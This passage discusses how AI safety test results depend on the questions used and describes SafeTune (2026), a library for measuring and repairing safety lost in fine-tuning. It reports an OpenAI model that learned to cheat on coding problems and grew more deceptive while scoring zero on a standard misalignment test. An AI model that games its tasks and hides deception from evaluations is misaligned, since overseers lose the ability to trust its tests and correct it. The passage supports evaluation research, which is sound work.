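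The results of safety testing also depend on the questions used. An OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on coding problems scored zero on the main misalignment test, yet it had become more deceptive. The findings on conditional misalignment suggest testing with prompts that resemble the new training data as well as with standard questions. *SafeTune* (2026) presents a software library for measuring and repairing lost safety. The library is meant for the developer who did the fine-tuning, since that developer has the original model and the training records. *SafeTune* does not establish whether the repairs survive another round of fine-tuning, or whether they work on somebody else's model when those records are missing.
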